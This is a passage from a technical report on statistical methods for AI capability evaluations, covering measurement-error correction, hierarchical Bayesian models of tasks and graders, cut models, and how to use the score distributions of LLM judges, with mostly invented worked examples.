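Instead of several random draws, regression calibration fills each gap once, with the expected true score given the measured one. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of prices for AI services, writes it as

calibrated score = μ + λ × (measured score − μ), where λ = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average for the AI model's group, and λ is the reliability ratio from the previous section, now calculated separately for each model based on its standard error. Calibration hardly changes a precise score but moves a noisy one most of the way to the group average. The second analyst then runs one ordinary regression on the calibrated scores.

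The analyst has to choose the group. Zhu tried three ways of setting μ. The estimated variance of true capability around μ was 0.275 when the group was models first priced in the same month, 0.376 when μ followed a linear trend over time, and 0.825 when μ was a single average for all models. For a model with a standard error of 0.5, λ would be 0.52 in the first case and 0.77 in the last. True capability is estimated to vary less within the narrower group, so the formula counts more of the differences between scores as noise.

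Regression calibration also assumes that the measurement error is unrelated to the true score and to the outcome. A judge that favours fluent answers would break this assumption if fluency itself helped novices in the laboratory. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers nutrition research, adds that the measured and reference values must have a linear relationship with constant scatter, and that the calibration must include the important covariates.

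The standard error from the final regression is also usually too small, because it is calculated as if μ and λ were known. *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (2016) explains that a Bayesian analysis avoids this by estimating the measurement error along with everything else. Resampling the data and repeating both stages each time gives a similar result. Regression calibration also passes on only one number per model, so it doesn't help with curved functions. In the five-step attack, it gives the plug-in answer of 3.1%.

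### One dataset, three slopes

Suppose a researcher has benchmark scores for six AI models and wants to know how well the scores predict the success rate of novices who use each model in a laboratory. The scores for models A and F come from a shorter version of the benchmark, so their standard errors are larger.

| Model | Score (standard error) | Novices' success rate | Calibrated score | Five plausible values |
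|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 (10) | 29% | 42 | 45, 40, 38, 53, 48 |
| B | 40 (5) | 22% | 42 | 43, 48, 41, 40, 38 |
| C | 45 (5) | 25% | 46 | 57, 47, 48, 43, 42 |
| D | 55 (5) | 37% | 54 | 53, 50, 47, 57, 46 |
| E | 60 (5) | 36% | 58 | 58, 58, 59, 62, 63 |
| F | 66 (10) | 31% | 58 | 60, 40, 50, 68, 55 |

The plug-in analysis regresses the success rates on the measured scores and finds a slope of 0.30, with a standard error of 0.19.

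Regression calibration requires τ², the variance of the true scores. The six scores have a variance of 152 and their squared standard errors average 50, so τ² is about 100. That makes λ 0.8 for the four precise scores and 0.5 for A and F. Model F's score of 66 is 16 points above the average of 50, so its calibrated score is 8 points above the average. The regression on the calibrated scores gives a slope of 0.61 with an ordinary standard error of 0.24.

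To generate plausible values, the researcher draws from a bell curve around each calibrated score, with a standard deviation of √(λs²). The standard deviation is 4.5 points for the precise scores and 7.1 for the others. The five regressions give slopes of 0.41, 0.35, 0.47, 0.43 and 0.47, which average 0.43. W is 0.096 and B is 0.003, so the standard error is √(0.096 + 1.2 × 0.003), or 0.32.

The three standard errors are large because there are only six models, and all three intervals overlap. But the researcher would probably quote the central estimates, which imply different levels of risk. For a future model with a true score of 80, the predicted success rate is 39% with the plug-in line, 43% with plausible values and 48% with regression calibration.

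### Draws that leave out the outcome

Plausible values give a slope much closer to the plug-in one than regression calibration does, even though they carry more uncertainty forward. This happens because the researcher made the draws using only the benchmark scores. If novices did better with a model than its score predicted, its true score is probably higher than its measured score, but the draws don't use that evidence.

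The size of the bias is easy to calculate when every score has the same standard error. In the previous section's laboratory example, the true slope was 0.6, τ² was 100 and s² was 25, so λ was 0.8. A draw based on the score alone is

draw = μ + λ × (measured score − μ) + random part

where the random part has variance λs². This part is unrelated to the outcome, so the covariance between the draws and the outcome is λ × 0.6 × τ². The variance of the draws is λ²(τ² + s²) + λs², which simplifies to τ². The draws therefore have the correct spread, but their slope is λ × 0.6, or 0.48. That is exactly the slope from the plug-in analysis. The researcher has propagated the uncertainty, obtained a wider interval and kept all the bias.

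Calibrated scores have no random part, so their variance is only λτ². The covariance is still λ × 0.6 × τ², so the λs cancel and the slope is 0.6.

Plausible values drawn without using the outcome can introduce bias that the point estimates didn't have. Many Bayesian scoring methods pull scores towards the average, and a plug-in regression on those scores has roughly the right slope. Replacing them with draws that omit the outcome makes the slope too shallow. In Zhu's data, the estimated effect of capability on price was 0.61 times as large with draws based only on benchmark scores as with point estimates.

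The remedy is to include the outcome, and every other variable in the later regression, in the model that generates the draws. Bhaktha and Lechner (2021), in *To Score or Not to Score?*, did this in simulations of personality and skills questionnaires, where they knew the true slopes. They ran 36 combinations of test length, item quality, sample size and other conditions, with 500 simulated datasets each. Some common methods of calculating a point score biased the skill's coefficient by up to 55% and the coefficient of a correlated variable by up to 20%. Scores pulled towards the average had only small biases in some conditions. Plausible values and a joint model performed well in every condition. The result supports plausible values only when the person making the draws has the outcome data.

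The people who grade an AI benchmark usually don't know who will use the scores or for what. An evaluator in 2026 can't include the results of a laboratory study run in 2027. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch between the stages "uncongeniality", and they usually advise including as many potentially relevant variables as possible when making the draws. For a benchmark, these might include the release date, developer, price, computing power and scores on other tests. Large educational surveys do something similar, but Junker and colleagues note that few organisations have the resources to do this, and that including many more variables than an analysis needs can create problems.

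The mismatch matters less when each score is precise. *What can we learn from Plausible Values?* compares the scores of Canadian boys and girls on PISA, an international school test, using draws that took gender into account and draws that didn't. Apart from sampling error, the two sets of distributions were indistinguishable. The number of test items needed for this depends on how strongly the omitted variable relates to ability. With λ at 0.98, leaving out the outcome would flatten the slope by only 2%, too little to detect in a study of 20 AI models. If λ is low, the evaluator should also pass on the likelihood or the raw marks, so that a later analyst can make new draws with the outcome included.

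### Adding noise to remove it

SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation, is useful when the later analysis is too complicated for a formula like λ. The analyst adds more random noise to the data, repeats the analysis, and records how the answer changes as the noise grows. The analyst then fits a curve to those answers and extends it back past the original noise level to estimate what the answer would be without noise.

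In the laboratory example, the plug-in slope is 0.48. Adding noise with the same variance as the original error lowers it to 0.40 on average, and adding noise with twice that variance lowers it to 0.34. If k is the variance of the added noise divided by that of the original error, the slope without any noise is at k = −1. A straight line fitted to the three points gives 0.54 there, an exponential curve gives 0.57 and a quadratic gives 0.58. The true slope is 0.60, so all three remove more than half the bias. Nobody can observe the slope at negative values of k, so the data can't be used to choose among them.

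METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, used SIMEX in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR knows the task lengths only roughly. For tasks that people completed under timed conditions, it assumed that the logarithm of the length has an error variance of 0.78²/n, where n is the number of successful human attempts. For tasks whose length a researcher had estimated, it used 1.05². METR then made 200 noisier copies of the data at each noise level, recalculated the time horizon for each copy, and fitted

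noisier horizon / original horizon = exp(c × k)

Setting k to −1 gives the corrected horizon, which is the original multiplied by exp(−c).

METR stresses how uncertain this is. Adding about as much noise as the data already contained raised the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the analysis by this measure, by between 0% and 150%. One of the more flexible success-rate curves never crossed 50% on some of the noisier datasets, which left no horizon to extrapolate from.

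Like regression calibration, SIMEX requires the analyst to know how large the errors are. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* suggests using both methods with assumed error variances when no better data exist. In the laboratory example, where the measured scores have a variance of 125, assuming a standard error of 3 points for each score would give a calibrated slope of 0.52, while assuming 7 would give 0.79. A researcher who doesn't know the error size should report the range of slopes rather than present one of them as the corrected result.

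### What the first analyst must keep

All these methods pass on some summary T of the raw marks Y. Blocker and Meng ask which summaries lose nothing. Their standard is sufficiency: T is sufficient if it gives the same likelihood as the full data for every value of the final quantity θ and the instrument's error parameters ξ,

L(θ, ξ | T) = L(θ, ξ | Y)

They prove that several teams can summarize their data separately without losing any information about θ if each team's summary is sufficient for its own true quantities X and its own instrument's errors ξ. This holds whatever model the second analyst later uses for how θ produces X. The proof assumes that the teams have described their instruments correctly and that, given the true quantities and the error parameters, one team's measurements are independent of another's.

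In the invented 50-task evaluation, if X is the model's true pass rate on each task and the judge's error rates are the same throughout, the safe summary is the number of passes and attempts for each task, plus four counts from the calibration set: good answers the judge passed, good answers it failed, bad answers it passed and bad answers it failed. These roughly one hundred numbers would fit in an appendix.

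A team can sometimes keep less. Blocker and Meng's "distributed separability condition" allows each team to use its own working model p̃ of its own part of X, so long as the second analyst's model has the form

p(X | θ) = ∫ [ p̃(X₁ | η) × p̃(X₂ | η) × … ] p(η | θ) dη

The teams' models must fit together once the second analyst links their parameters, η, through a higher-level model. If they do, each team's summary only has to be sufficient for its own working model. The teams don't have to know θ or agree on the final analysis, but their working models must be flexible enough to contain that analysis. For instance, if a team allows for any pattern of correlations between abilities and the second analyst later assumes that some are zero, the team's summary still includes all the information the analyst needs, along with some the analyst doesn't.

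Blocker and Meng also show that the teams' summaries can be safe with every instrument only if they would be sufficient for θ when the teams saw X itself. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that the summaries are safe. In one counterexample, each team takes several readings of a quantity, assumes they are equally precise and passes on the average. If the readings differ a lot in precision, the second analyst can no longer give the less precise ones less weight. An evaluator who averages the marks of a good judge and a poor one makes the same mistake.

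The first analyst also has to decide whether to account for ξ or leave that to the next analyst. An evaluator could average over the judge's possible error rates before passing on the result. This saves the forecaster work, but the forecaster then can't check the evaluator's assumptions or revise them when better calibration data arrive. The guarantee also requires the errors of each team's instrument to be independent. If two labs use the same AI judge and each averages over its error rates separately, the forecaster will treat one judge's leniency as two independent errors and make the interval too narrow.

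When a summary does lose something, Blocker and Meng measure the loss by the fraction of missing information, F. With plenty of data and maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameter values that make the data most probable,

variance using Y / variance using T → 1 − F

If F is 0.2, the summary makes the variance of the final estimate 25% larger, as though the first analyst had discarded a fifth of the data. F depends on what is being estimated, so a summary can preserve nearly all the information about each of two quantities and still be poor for estimating the difference between them.

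### When more information hurts, and when less helps

The fraction F assumes that the second analyst makes the best use of the input they receive. Blocker and Meng call a set of procedures "risk monotone" if extra input never increases the expected loss. Whenever T₁ can be calculated from T₂, the procedure for T₂ must have an expected loss no higher than that of the procedure for T₁. An analyst who weights tasks by textbook standard errors, and so puts all the weight on tasks with no variation, violates this condition. Deriving every procedure from the same complete and correct probability model guarantees risk monotonicity, at least in large samples under the usual conditions. This is demanding because the second analyst must know exactly how the first one produced the input.

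Even a capable analyst can sometimes get a better estimate from less data. Suppose an AI judge marks each of n answers twice, and an analyst wants to know the variance σ² of the judge's random inconsistency. Each answer has an unknown true quality. A single-phase maximum likelihood analysis estimates all n qualities along with σ², and its estimate of σ² converges to half the true value as n grows. Each new answer adds another unknown quality along with its two marks, so the estimates of individual qualities never become precise enough, and the analysis treats part of the judge's noise as quality.

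If the first analyst passes on only the difference between the two marks for each answer, the true quality cancels. The differences have variance 2σ², and maximum likelihood applied to them estimates σ² correctly. This is a version of a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948. Blocker and Meng use it to show that a staged analysis can beat a single-phase one when the number of unknown error parameters grows with the data. Bayesian methods don't automatically avoid the problem, because in such cases the answer can depend on the prior even with unlimited data.

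Using only the differences has an advantage over standard methods applied to all the data, but a careful joint model of the qualities could also estimate σ² correctly. The differences also contain no information about how good the answers were. Blocker and Meng conclude that no summary can serve every purpose, and that a summary designed for one later procedure may be a terrible input for another.

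In the laboratory example, calibrated scores gave the right slope, and draws that omitted the outcome didn't. Those draws would work better if a regulator wanted to know what share of AI models have true scores more than 20 points above average. If the true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the answer is 2.3%. The draws give 2.3%, because they have the correct spread. The measured scores are too spread out and give 3.7%, while the calibrated scores are too close together and give 1.3%.

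## Models that estimate graders, tasks and capability together

An evaluator who has all the marks doesn't need to pass summaries from one stage to the next. They can instead fit a joint model, a single statistical model that estimates the judge's errors, the difficulty of the tasks, the AI model's capability and the final quantity together. The UK AI Security Institute published two papers in 2025 that apply this approach to AI evaluations, one on the layers of tasks and one on the graders. Numbers without a named source are again invented.

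### Tasks inside domains inside AI models

In *HiBayES*, the AI Security Institute treats evaluation results as nested. An AI model makes several attempts at each task, and the tasks belong to domains such as coding or reasoning. With i for the AI model, j for the domain and k for the task, a model of this kind is

passesᵢⱼₖ ~ Binomial(attemptsᵢⱼₖ, pᵢⱼₖ)

logit(pᵢⱼₖ) = taskᵢⱼₖ

taskᵢⱼₖ ~ Normal(domainᵢⱼ, σ₁)

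domainᵢⱼ ~ Normal(modelᵢ, σ₂)

modelᵢ ~ Normal(μ, σ₃)

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution". The binomial line describes chance variation between attempts that share a success rate p. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), converts that rate to a scale without limits, on which 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. The other lines describe how tasks scatter around their domain's average, domains around their AI model's average, and AI models around a common average μ. The analyst estimates the three σs along with the other unknowns. The paper's version of this model has the same structure, but its bottom layer is a whole benchmark instead of a task.

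The nesting produces partial pooling, in which the estimate for each task uses its own results and also borrows from the rest of its group. The arithmetic is simplest in a variant called the beta-binomial, in which the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution with average m and concentration κ (kappa). If m and κ are known,

estimated rate = (passes + κ × m) / (attempts + κ)

The group average carries the same weight as κ extra attempts at each task. If the tasks differ a lot, κ is small and each task's estimate depends mostly on its own results.

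In the invented 50-task evaluation from the first section, m is 40% and the spread of the task scores implies a κ of about 1.2. The table compares this with a group of more similar tasks, where κ is 10.

| Passes | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate, κ = 1.2 | 9% | 86% | 1% | 98% |
| Estimated rate, κ = 10 | 29% | 57% | 8% | 88% |

Estimates for tasks with few attempts move furthest towards the group average. Here every task had four attempts, so all the estimates move by the same proportion and their average over the 50 tasks stays at 40%. But a task with no passes now has a standard error of about 12 points, where the usual formula gives zero, so a later analysis that weights tasks by their precision won't give that task all the weight.

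Partial pooling can also hide an exception. If an AI model passes a dangerous task in four out of four attempts but does worse on the other tasks in its group, its estimated pass rate on that task could be 57%. An evaluator who cares about individual tasks should run more attempts at those tasks and not rely on the group average.

### Comparisons with simpler analyses

The AI Security Institute compared its nested models with simpler methods on real benchmark results. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The nested model estimated its success rate at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%).

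The paper warns that the ordinary standard errors were much narrower than these intervals and could mislead readers, but a 95% interval is always wider than a standard error. The usual formula gives 95% intervals of 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, so the nested model added almost nothing to the stated uncertainty for either domain.

The plain average over all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The nested model's overall estimate is around 66%, halfway between the two domains. An evaluator could get a similar figure by averaging the two domain scores, but according to the paper the resulting standard error is unreliable. The plain average and the nested estimate differ because they weight the domains differently, and the right weights depend on what the score is for.

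Another comparison tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions each. Ordinary t-tests showed GPT-4o ahead on DS-1000, a coding test, and BoolQ, a reading test. The nested model supported the same conclusions, with intervals of 34–40% for Claude and 47–53% for GPT-4o on DS-1000, and 75–78% and 80–83% on BoolQ. The paper counts it as an advantage that these intervals show the size of each difference, but an ordinary confidence interval for the difference would show that too.

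The choice of statistical model mattered more on GAIA, a test of AI agents with 165 tasks. The data consisted of 11,650 attempts by four AI models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the attempts either all passed or all failed. A plain binomial model doesn't fit this pattern well because it doesn't allow enough variation between tasks. The beta-binomial model did better on WAIC, which estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data.

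None of these comparisons had a known true success rate, so they can't show which method is more accurate. The paper recommends the approach especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but both of its datasets contain thousands of results.

### Keeping the rubric's levels

The nested model treats each pass or fail as correct. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) also models the graders. This lets an evaluator assess the AI judge and answer the original research question in one analysis, according to *LLM judges on trial*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of that work.

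Their method for rubric scores is an ordered-response model. It places each mark on a continuous scale at a position q, and a series of cutpoints, c₁, c₂ and so on, divides that scale into the rubric's levels. The probability of a mark at or below the jth level is

1 / (1 + e^−(cⱼ − q))

The position q is a sum of terms:

q = overall average + grader's leniency + AI model's quality + task's easiness + adjustment for this grader with this AI model + grader's taste for length × length

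Dubois and colleagues add these terms in separate examples and don't fit them all at once. Their length example uses choices between two answers, but they note that the same term would work for rubric scores.

Suppose a rubric runs from 0 to 4 and the cutpoints are −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5. For an answer whose position is 0 under a neutral judge, the probabilities are:

| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Pass (3 or 4) |
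|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12% | 26% | 35% | 19% | 8% | 27% |
| Too lenient by 1 | 5% | 13% | 32% | 32% | 18% | 50% |

Leniency changes the probability of every level, so even answers that are nowhere near passing help the analyst estimate it.

Reducing the marks to pass or fail, with a pass mark of 3, would discard about 37% of the information that answers like this give about average quality. The evaluator would need nearly 60% more answers to make up for it. For a weaker AI model whose answers have a position of −3, only 2% pass, and the pass mark discards about 91% of the information. Someone watching for early signs of a dangerous capability would therefore gain a lot by keeping the original marks.

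This gain depends on every level of the rubric measuring the same underlying quality. If clear writing moves an answer from level 0 to level 1 but expertise moves it from level 3 to level 4, progress at the lower levels is weak evidence about progress at the higher ones. When a policy requires a pass rate, the analyst can still calculate it from the fitted model for any pass mark.

The cutpoints also show how unevenly a rubric measures quality. In one simulated example with scores from 1 to 10, moving from 6 to 7 required an improvement of 1.82 on the underlying scale, while moving from 9 to 10 required only 0.62. An average gain of one point therefore represents different amounts of improvement for different AI models, depending on where their scores start.

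### Biases in simulated marks

*Skewed Score* uses only simulated data. In the simplest example, a human and an AI judge each score 100 answers, and the fitted model shows that the AI judge gives lower scores. When the 100 answers come from two AI models responding to the same 50 questions, the analysis separates the judge's harshness from the difference in quality between the AI models. When the data are choices between pairs of answers, the analysis detects that the AI judge prefers longer answers.

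The evidence for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour AI models from its own family, is weaker. The relevant intervals partly overlap, and Dubois and colleagues say a firm conclusion would need more data.

These examples show that the method can find a bias when the statistical model has a suitable form, but they provide no evidence about how large such biases are in real judges. Dubois and colleagues interpret the effects mainly by whether the intervals exclude zero. A stricter test would repeat each simulation many times and count how often the intervals contained the values used to generate the data.

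### From posterior draws to a later estimate

Fitting a joint model by simulation produces many draws from the posterior. Each draw is one possible set of values for all the unknowns, such as each judge's leniency and each AI model's quality. To estimate a later quantity, the analyst calculates it once for every draw.

Dubois and colleagues calculate a range of values, instead of one number, for Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between graders. They repeatedly simulate marks from the posterior and calculate alpha from each set. In their example, alpha is below zero, so the graders agree less than they would by chance. Subtracting each grader's leniency before simulating the marks raises alpha substantially. Most of the disagreement therefore came from some graders consistently scoring higher than others.

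A risk estimate can use the draws in the same way. Suppose an attack has two steps, the same judge graded both, and the posterior consists of these four draws (a real analysis would use thousands):

| Draw | Judge's leniency | True success rate, step 1 | True success rate, step 2 | Both steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 40% | 40% | 16% |
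| 4 | 1.2 | 30% | 30% | 9% |

If the judge was more lenient, the same marks imply lower true success rates at both steps. The last column averages about 24%, whereas a plug-in analysis would multiply the two steps' averages, 45% and 50%, and get 22.5%. The evaluator can publish the draws for forecasters, much like plausible values, but must keep each row together to preserve the link between the steps.

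### Priors, computing and unpublished marks

When data are scarce, the prior can largely determine how much pooling occurs. In the first two HiBayES comparisons, the prior for σ₂, which measures how much domains differ, puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the logit scale. Claude's coding and reasoning results differ by about 1.8 on that scale, and with thousands of answers, the data easily outweighed the prior.

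Suppose an AI model passes 14 of 20 attempts in one domain, or 70%, and its average across domains is 50%. The estimate for that domain is 51% if σ₂ is 0.1, 61% if σ₂ is 0.5, and 67% if σ₂ is 1. An evaluation with only two or three domains provides little evidence about σ₂, so the analyst's choice of prior could determine which of these estimates the evaluator reports.

The AI Security Institute replies that Bayesian analysts state their priors openly, so other researchers can criticise those priors. It also recommends simulating data from the prior alone to check that the results look plausible. That is a reasonable defence of using priors, but the estimate still depends on which prior is chosen, so an evaluator with little data should report the estimate under several plausible priors.

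Computing cost is a smaller problem. The AI Security Institute's default is 2,000 warm-up steps and then 2,000 to 4,000 draws in each of four parallel runs. This costs little compared with running an AI agent on a task, which can cost hundreds of dollars. The analyst then has to check that the four runs agree and that the sampler didn't fail numerically. These checks can't detect a wrong assumption, because a sampler can work perfectly on a bad model, so the Institute intends its software for people who have already explored their data and proposed candidate models.

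Many outsiders can't fit a joint model because they don't have the marks. Most evaluation reports focus on point estimates, but the nested model needs the number of passes and attempts for each task, and estimating a grader's leniency requires knowing which grader gave each mark. The joint model of METR's data, covered in a later section, also needs results at this level of detail.

### Separating the judge from the answers

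A more basic problem is that we can't tell from the marks alone whether the judges are lenient or the answers are good. In the ordered-response model, adding 1 to every judge's leniency and subtracting 1 from every AI model's quality leaves every q unchanged. Both versions fit the data equally well, so only the prior, or marks from a trusted grader, can favour one over the other.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how this misleads people who use simpler statistics. Zhu constructed 210 science answers so that every item on a ten-item checklist had a known correct mark, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. In the 180 answers with usable verdicts, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing items and rejected 0.1% of those present.

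Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard measure of a test's internal consistency, and got 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones. The close match was partly a coincidence, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised KR-20. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, so it is a poor guide to the judge's accuracy. A more elaborate model would also have difficulty estimating that accuracy with one judge and one prompt, because nothing about the grading varies.

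Adding more AI judges shows how their scores differ but not which judge is right. Suppose judge A scores a model from its own family 2 points above a rival, while judge B scores the two equally. Judge A might be favouring its own family by 2 points, or the model might be 2 points better and judge B might be marking it down. Human scores on the same answers can settle this if the humans are trustworthy, and Dubois and colleagues suggest treating human scores as a form of ground truth.

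The solution is to include a calibration set in the joint model. If the calibration set is small, the judge's leniency stays uncertain and the final interval should be wide.

### Feedback and cut models

In a joint model, every part of the data can influence every unknown, so a wrong assumption in one part can distort the others. *Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models* (2021) illustrates this with 100 sound measurements of a quantity whose true value is 0, and 1,000 measurements with a bias of 1. In an AI evaluation, the sound measurements could be human marks and the biased ones could come from a lenient AI judge.

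Suppose each mark has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst wrongly assumes the judge's bias is small, giving it a prior standard deviation of 0.1. The joint model would estimate the true quality at about 0.48, with a standard error of 0.07. The human marks alone would give about 0, with a standard error of 0.1. Having the AI judge mark more answers wouldn't help, because the joint estimate would approach 0.5. If the prior allowed for a large bias, with a standard deviation of 10, the joint estimate would be almost exactly 0.

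A "cut" model blocks this kind of feedback. Using the report's earlier notation, let ξ stand for the judge's error rates, C for the calibration set, Y for the marks in the main evaluation and θ for the final quantity. Three ways to estimate θ are

plug-in: p(θ | ξ̂, Y)

cut: p(θ | ξ, Y) × p(ξ | C)

full joint model: p(θ | ξ, Y) × p(ξ | C, Y)

The plug-in analysis uses one estimate of the error rates, ξ̂. The cut model uses the whole range of error rates that the calibration set supports, so it carries its uncertainty about them into θ (*Cutting Feedback in Misspecified Copula Models*, 2023). Unlike in the full joint model, the main evaluation can't change the estimated error rates. To fit a cut model, the analyst draws error rates from p(ξ | C), estimates θ as though those rates were correct, and repeats this many times.

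Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, used the method on data from 13 countries relating human papillomavirus infection to cervical cancer. Surveys measured how common the infection was, and cancer registries counted the cases. In the full model, the cancer counts could alter the estimated infection rates, while in the cut model those rates were estimated from the surveys alone. The two posteriors for the slope relating infection to cancer barely overlapped. Plummer considered the assumed form of this relationship speculative, which was a reason to prefer the cut, but the true slope is unknown.

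Plummer also found that a popular program's shortcut for fitting cut models was unreliable. Three sampling methods gave three different answers, and each passed the usual convergence check. Drawing the infection rates repeatedly and running a separate fit for each draw avoided the problem.

Blocking feedback can pull an estimated slope toward zero, an effect called attenuation. In the previous section's laboratory example, drawing AI models' true scores without using the novices' results gave a slope of 0.48 instead of 0.60. Those draws came from a cut model, since the outcome had no influence on the estimated scores. The HPV study also has a noisy predictor and draws made without using the outcome, so attenuation could explain part of the gap between its two slopes.

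Feedback can also correct a poor estimate of the judge. Suppose we estimate from a calibration set that a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe outputs, but it flags only 3% of all 10,000 outputs in the main evaluation. If its error rates are the same in both, the false positive rate can't be much above 3%. A full model uses the main evaluation to lower the estimate, while a cut model keeps it at 5%.

A cut therefore makes most sense when the analyst has good calibration data but doubts the model of capability or risk. The feedback is useful when noisy scores are the predictors in a regression whose assumptions the analyst trusts. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) lists the choice between cutting and allowing feedback among the main difficulties of the method, along with harder computation.

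Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, propose choosing between versions of an analysis by predictive accuracy. They score each version by the probability it assigns to each new observation, given only the earlier observations. When the second stage has plenty of data, they expect a plug-in analysis to predict that data worse than the full model does. The cut model could predict it better or worse than the full model, even with unlimited data.

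They caution that a model can predict well and still give an incorrect estimate, because a parameter can change meaning between parts of the model. For example, a judge's leniency on short calibration answers may differ from its leniency on long answers in the main evaluation. In that case, the calibration set should include long answers too, since neither cutting the feedback nor keeping it would supply the missing evidence.

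## Experiments on reducing a graded judgement to a single label

A language model acting as a judge computes a probability for every mark on the scale, but the evaluator's software usually keeps only the most likely mark. In the first section's invented example, that mark was a fail, even though the answer had a 55% chance of deserving a pass. If the probabilities were right, about 55 of 100 such answers would deserve a pass, but keeping only the most likely marks would give a pass rate of zero.

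Several experiments measure how much reducing a graded judgement to a single label worsens results, though mostly for ranking answers, judges or AI models. As before, numbers without a named source are invented.

### The most likely mark and the average

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, gave four AI judges pairs of answers for which people had already said which was better. In the simplest version, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9. They compared the two most likely scores, then the two probability-weighted averages, and counted a tie as half right. Across all their judges, prompts and datasets, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are the results for two of the judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs:

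| Judge | Reasons before scoring | Accuracy with most likely score | Accuracy with average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Ties account for nearly all of the 4-point difference. When GPT-4o didn't reason first, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the averages picked the better answer 72% of the time. This explains 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 points. A finer scale that ran to 99 didn't reduce ties between the most likely scores, which still occurred on 20% of pairs. Rounding the average to a whole number worked much better on the finer scale, with ties on only 3% of pairs.

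This gain may not carry over to pass rates, which have no ties to break. A more relevant result comes from MT-Bench, where several people compared each pair of answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, using the average score instead of the most likely score reduced the mean squared gap between the judge's preference and the people's average preference by a third, from 0.145 to 0.097. The average therefore preserved some information about how close the two answers were.

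When GPT-4o reasoned before scoring, the spread of its scores on RewardBench narrowed from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Wang and colleagues think this happens because the judge commits to one line of argument. The four judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones usually reason before they answer, so the probabilities on their final score may leave out much of their uncertainty. An evaluator could instead run the judge several times and keep all the scores, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this. Repeated runs would capture some of the self-inconsistency that Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured across several text-generation tasks in *Rating Roulette*.

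AI judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so evaluators ask twice, with the order swapped. One experiment tested when to combine the two judgements, using Llama-3.1-8B as a judge that chose between "better", "equal" and "worse". Combining its two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities first and then taking the most likely option gave 73.1%. When the two verdicts contradicted each other, the judge had often given one a much higher probability than the other, and the final labels didn't record this difference.

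The natural way to estimate a pass rate is to add up each answer's probability of passing, but this works only if the probabilities are right on average. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On two benchmarks with yes/no criteria, Jev's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points. The Decider's differed by 8 points on one benchmark and 15 on the other, where it was overconfident about both yes and no answers. An evaluator should therefore check the probabilities against human marks before adding them up.

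Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, put an interval around each of the judge's scores instead of reporting the score alone. They use conformal prediction, which sets the width of the intervals for new answers based on the judge's errors on answers with known marks. They report that the intervals contain the correct mark as often as intended, and suggest using the midpoint as a less biased score. But separate intervals for 200 answers don't give an interval for the pass rate, because they don't show whether the judge's errors on different answers are correlated.

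### When more than one mark is reasonable

Human marks vary too, and *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains AI judges to reproduce the whole distribution of human ratings. This can still go wrong if the raters had to choose one option when they considered several acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, model this as

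O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* gives the share of raters who would accept each possible set of options after careful thought. E gives the probability that a careless mistake turns one set into another, and F gives the probability that a rater with a given set picks each option in it. O is the resulting distribution of single choices, which is normally all the evaluator sees. The model assumes that E and F are the same for all raters, so it can't represent experts who resolve doubtful cases differently from everyone else.

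Suppose raters and two AI judges have to say whether an output is toxic, and nobody makes careless mistakes:

| | Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept either | Choose "yes" when forced | Accept "yes" at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

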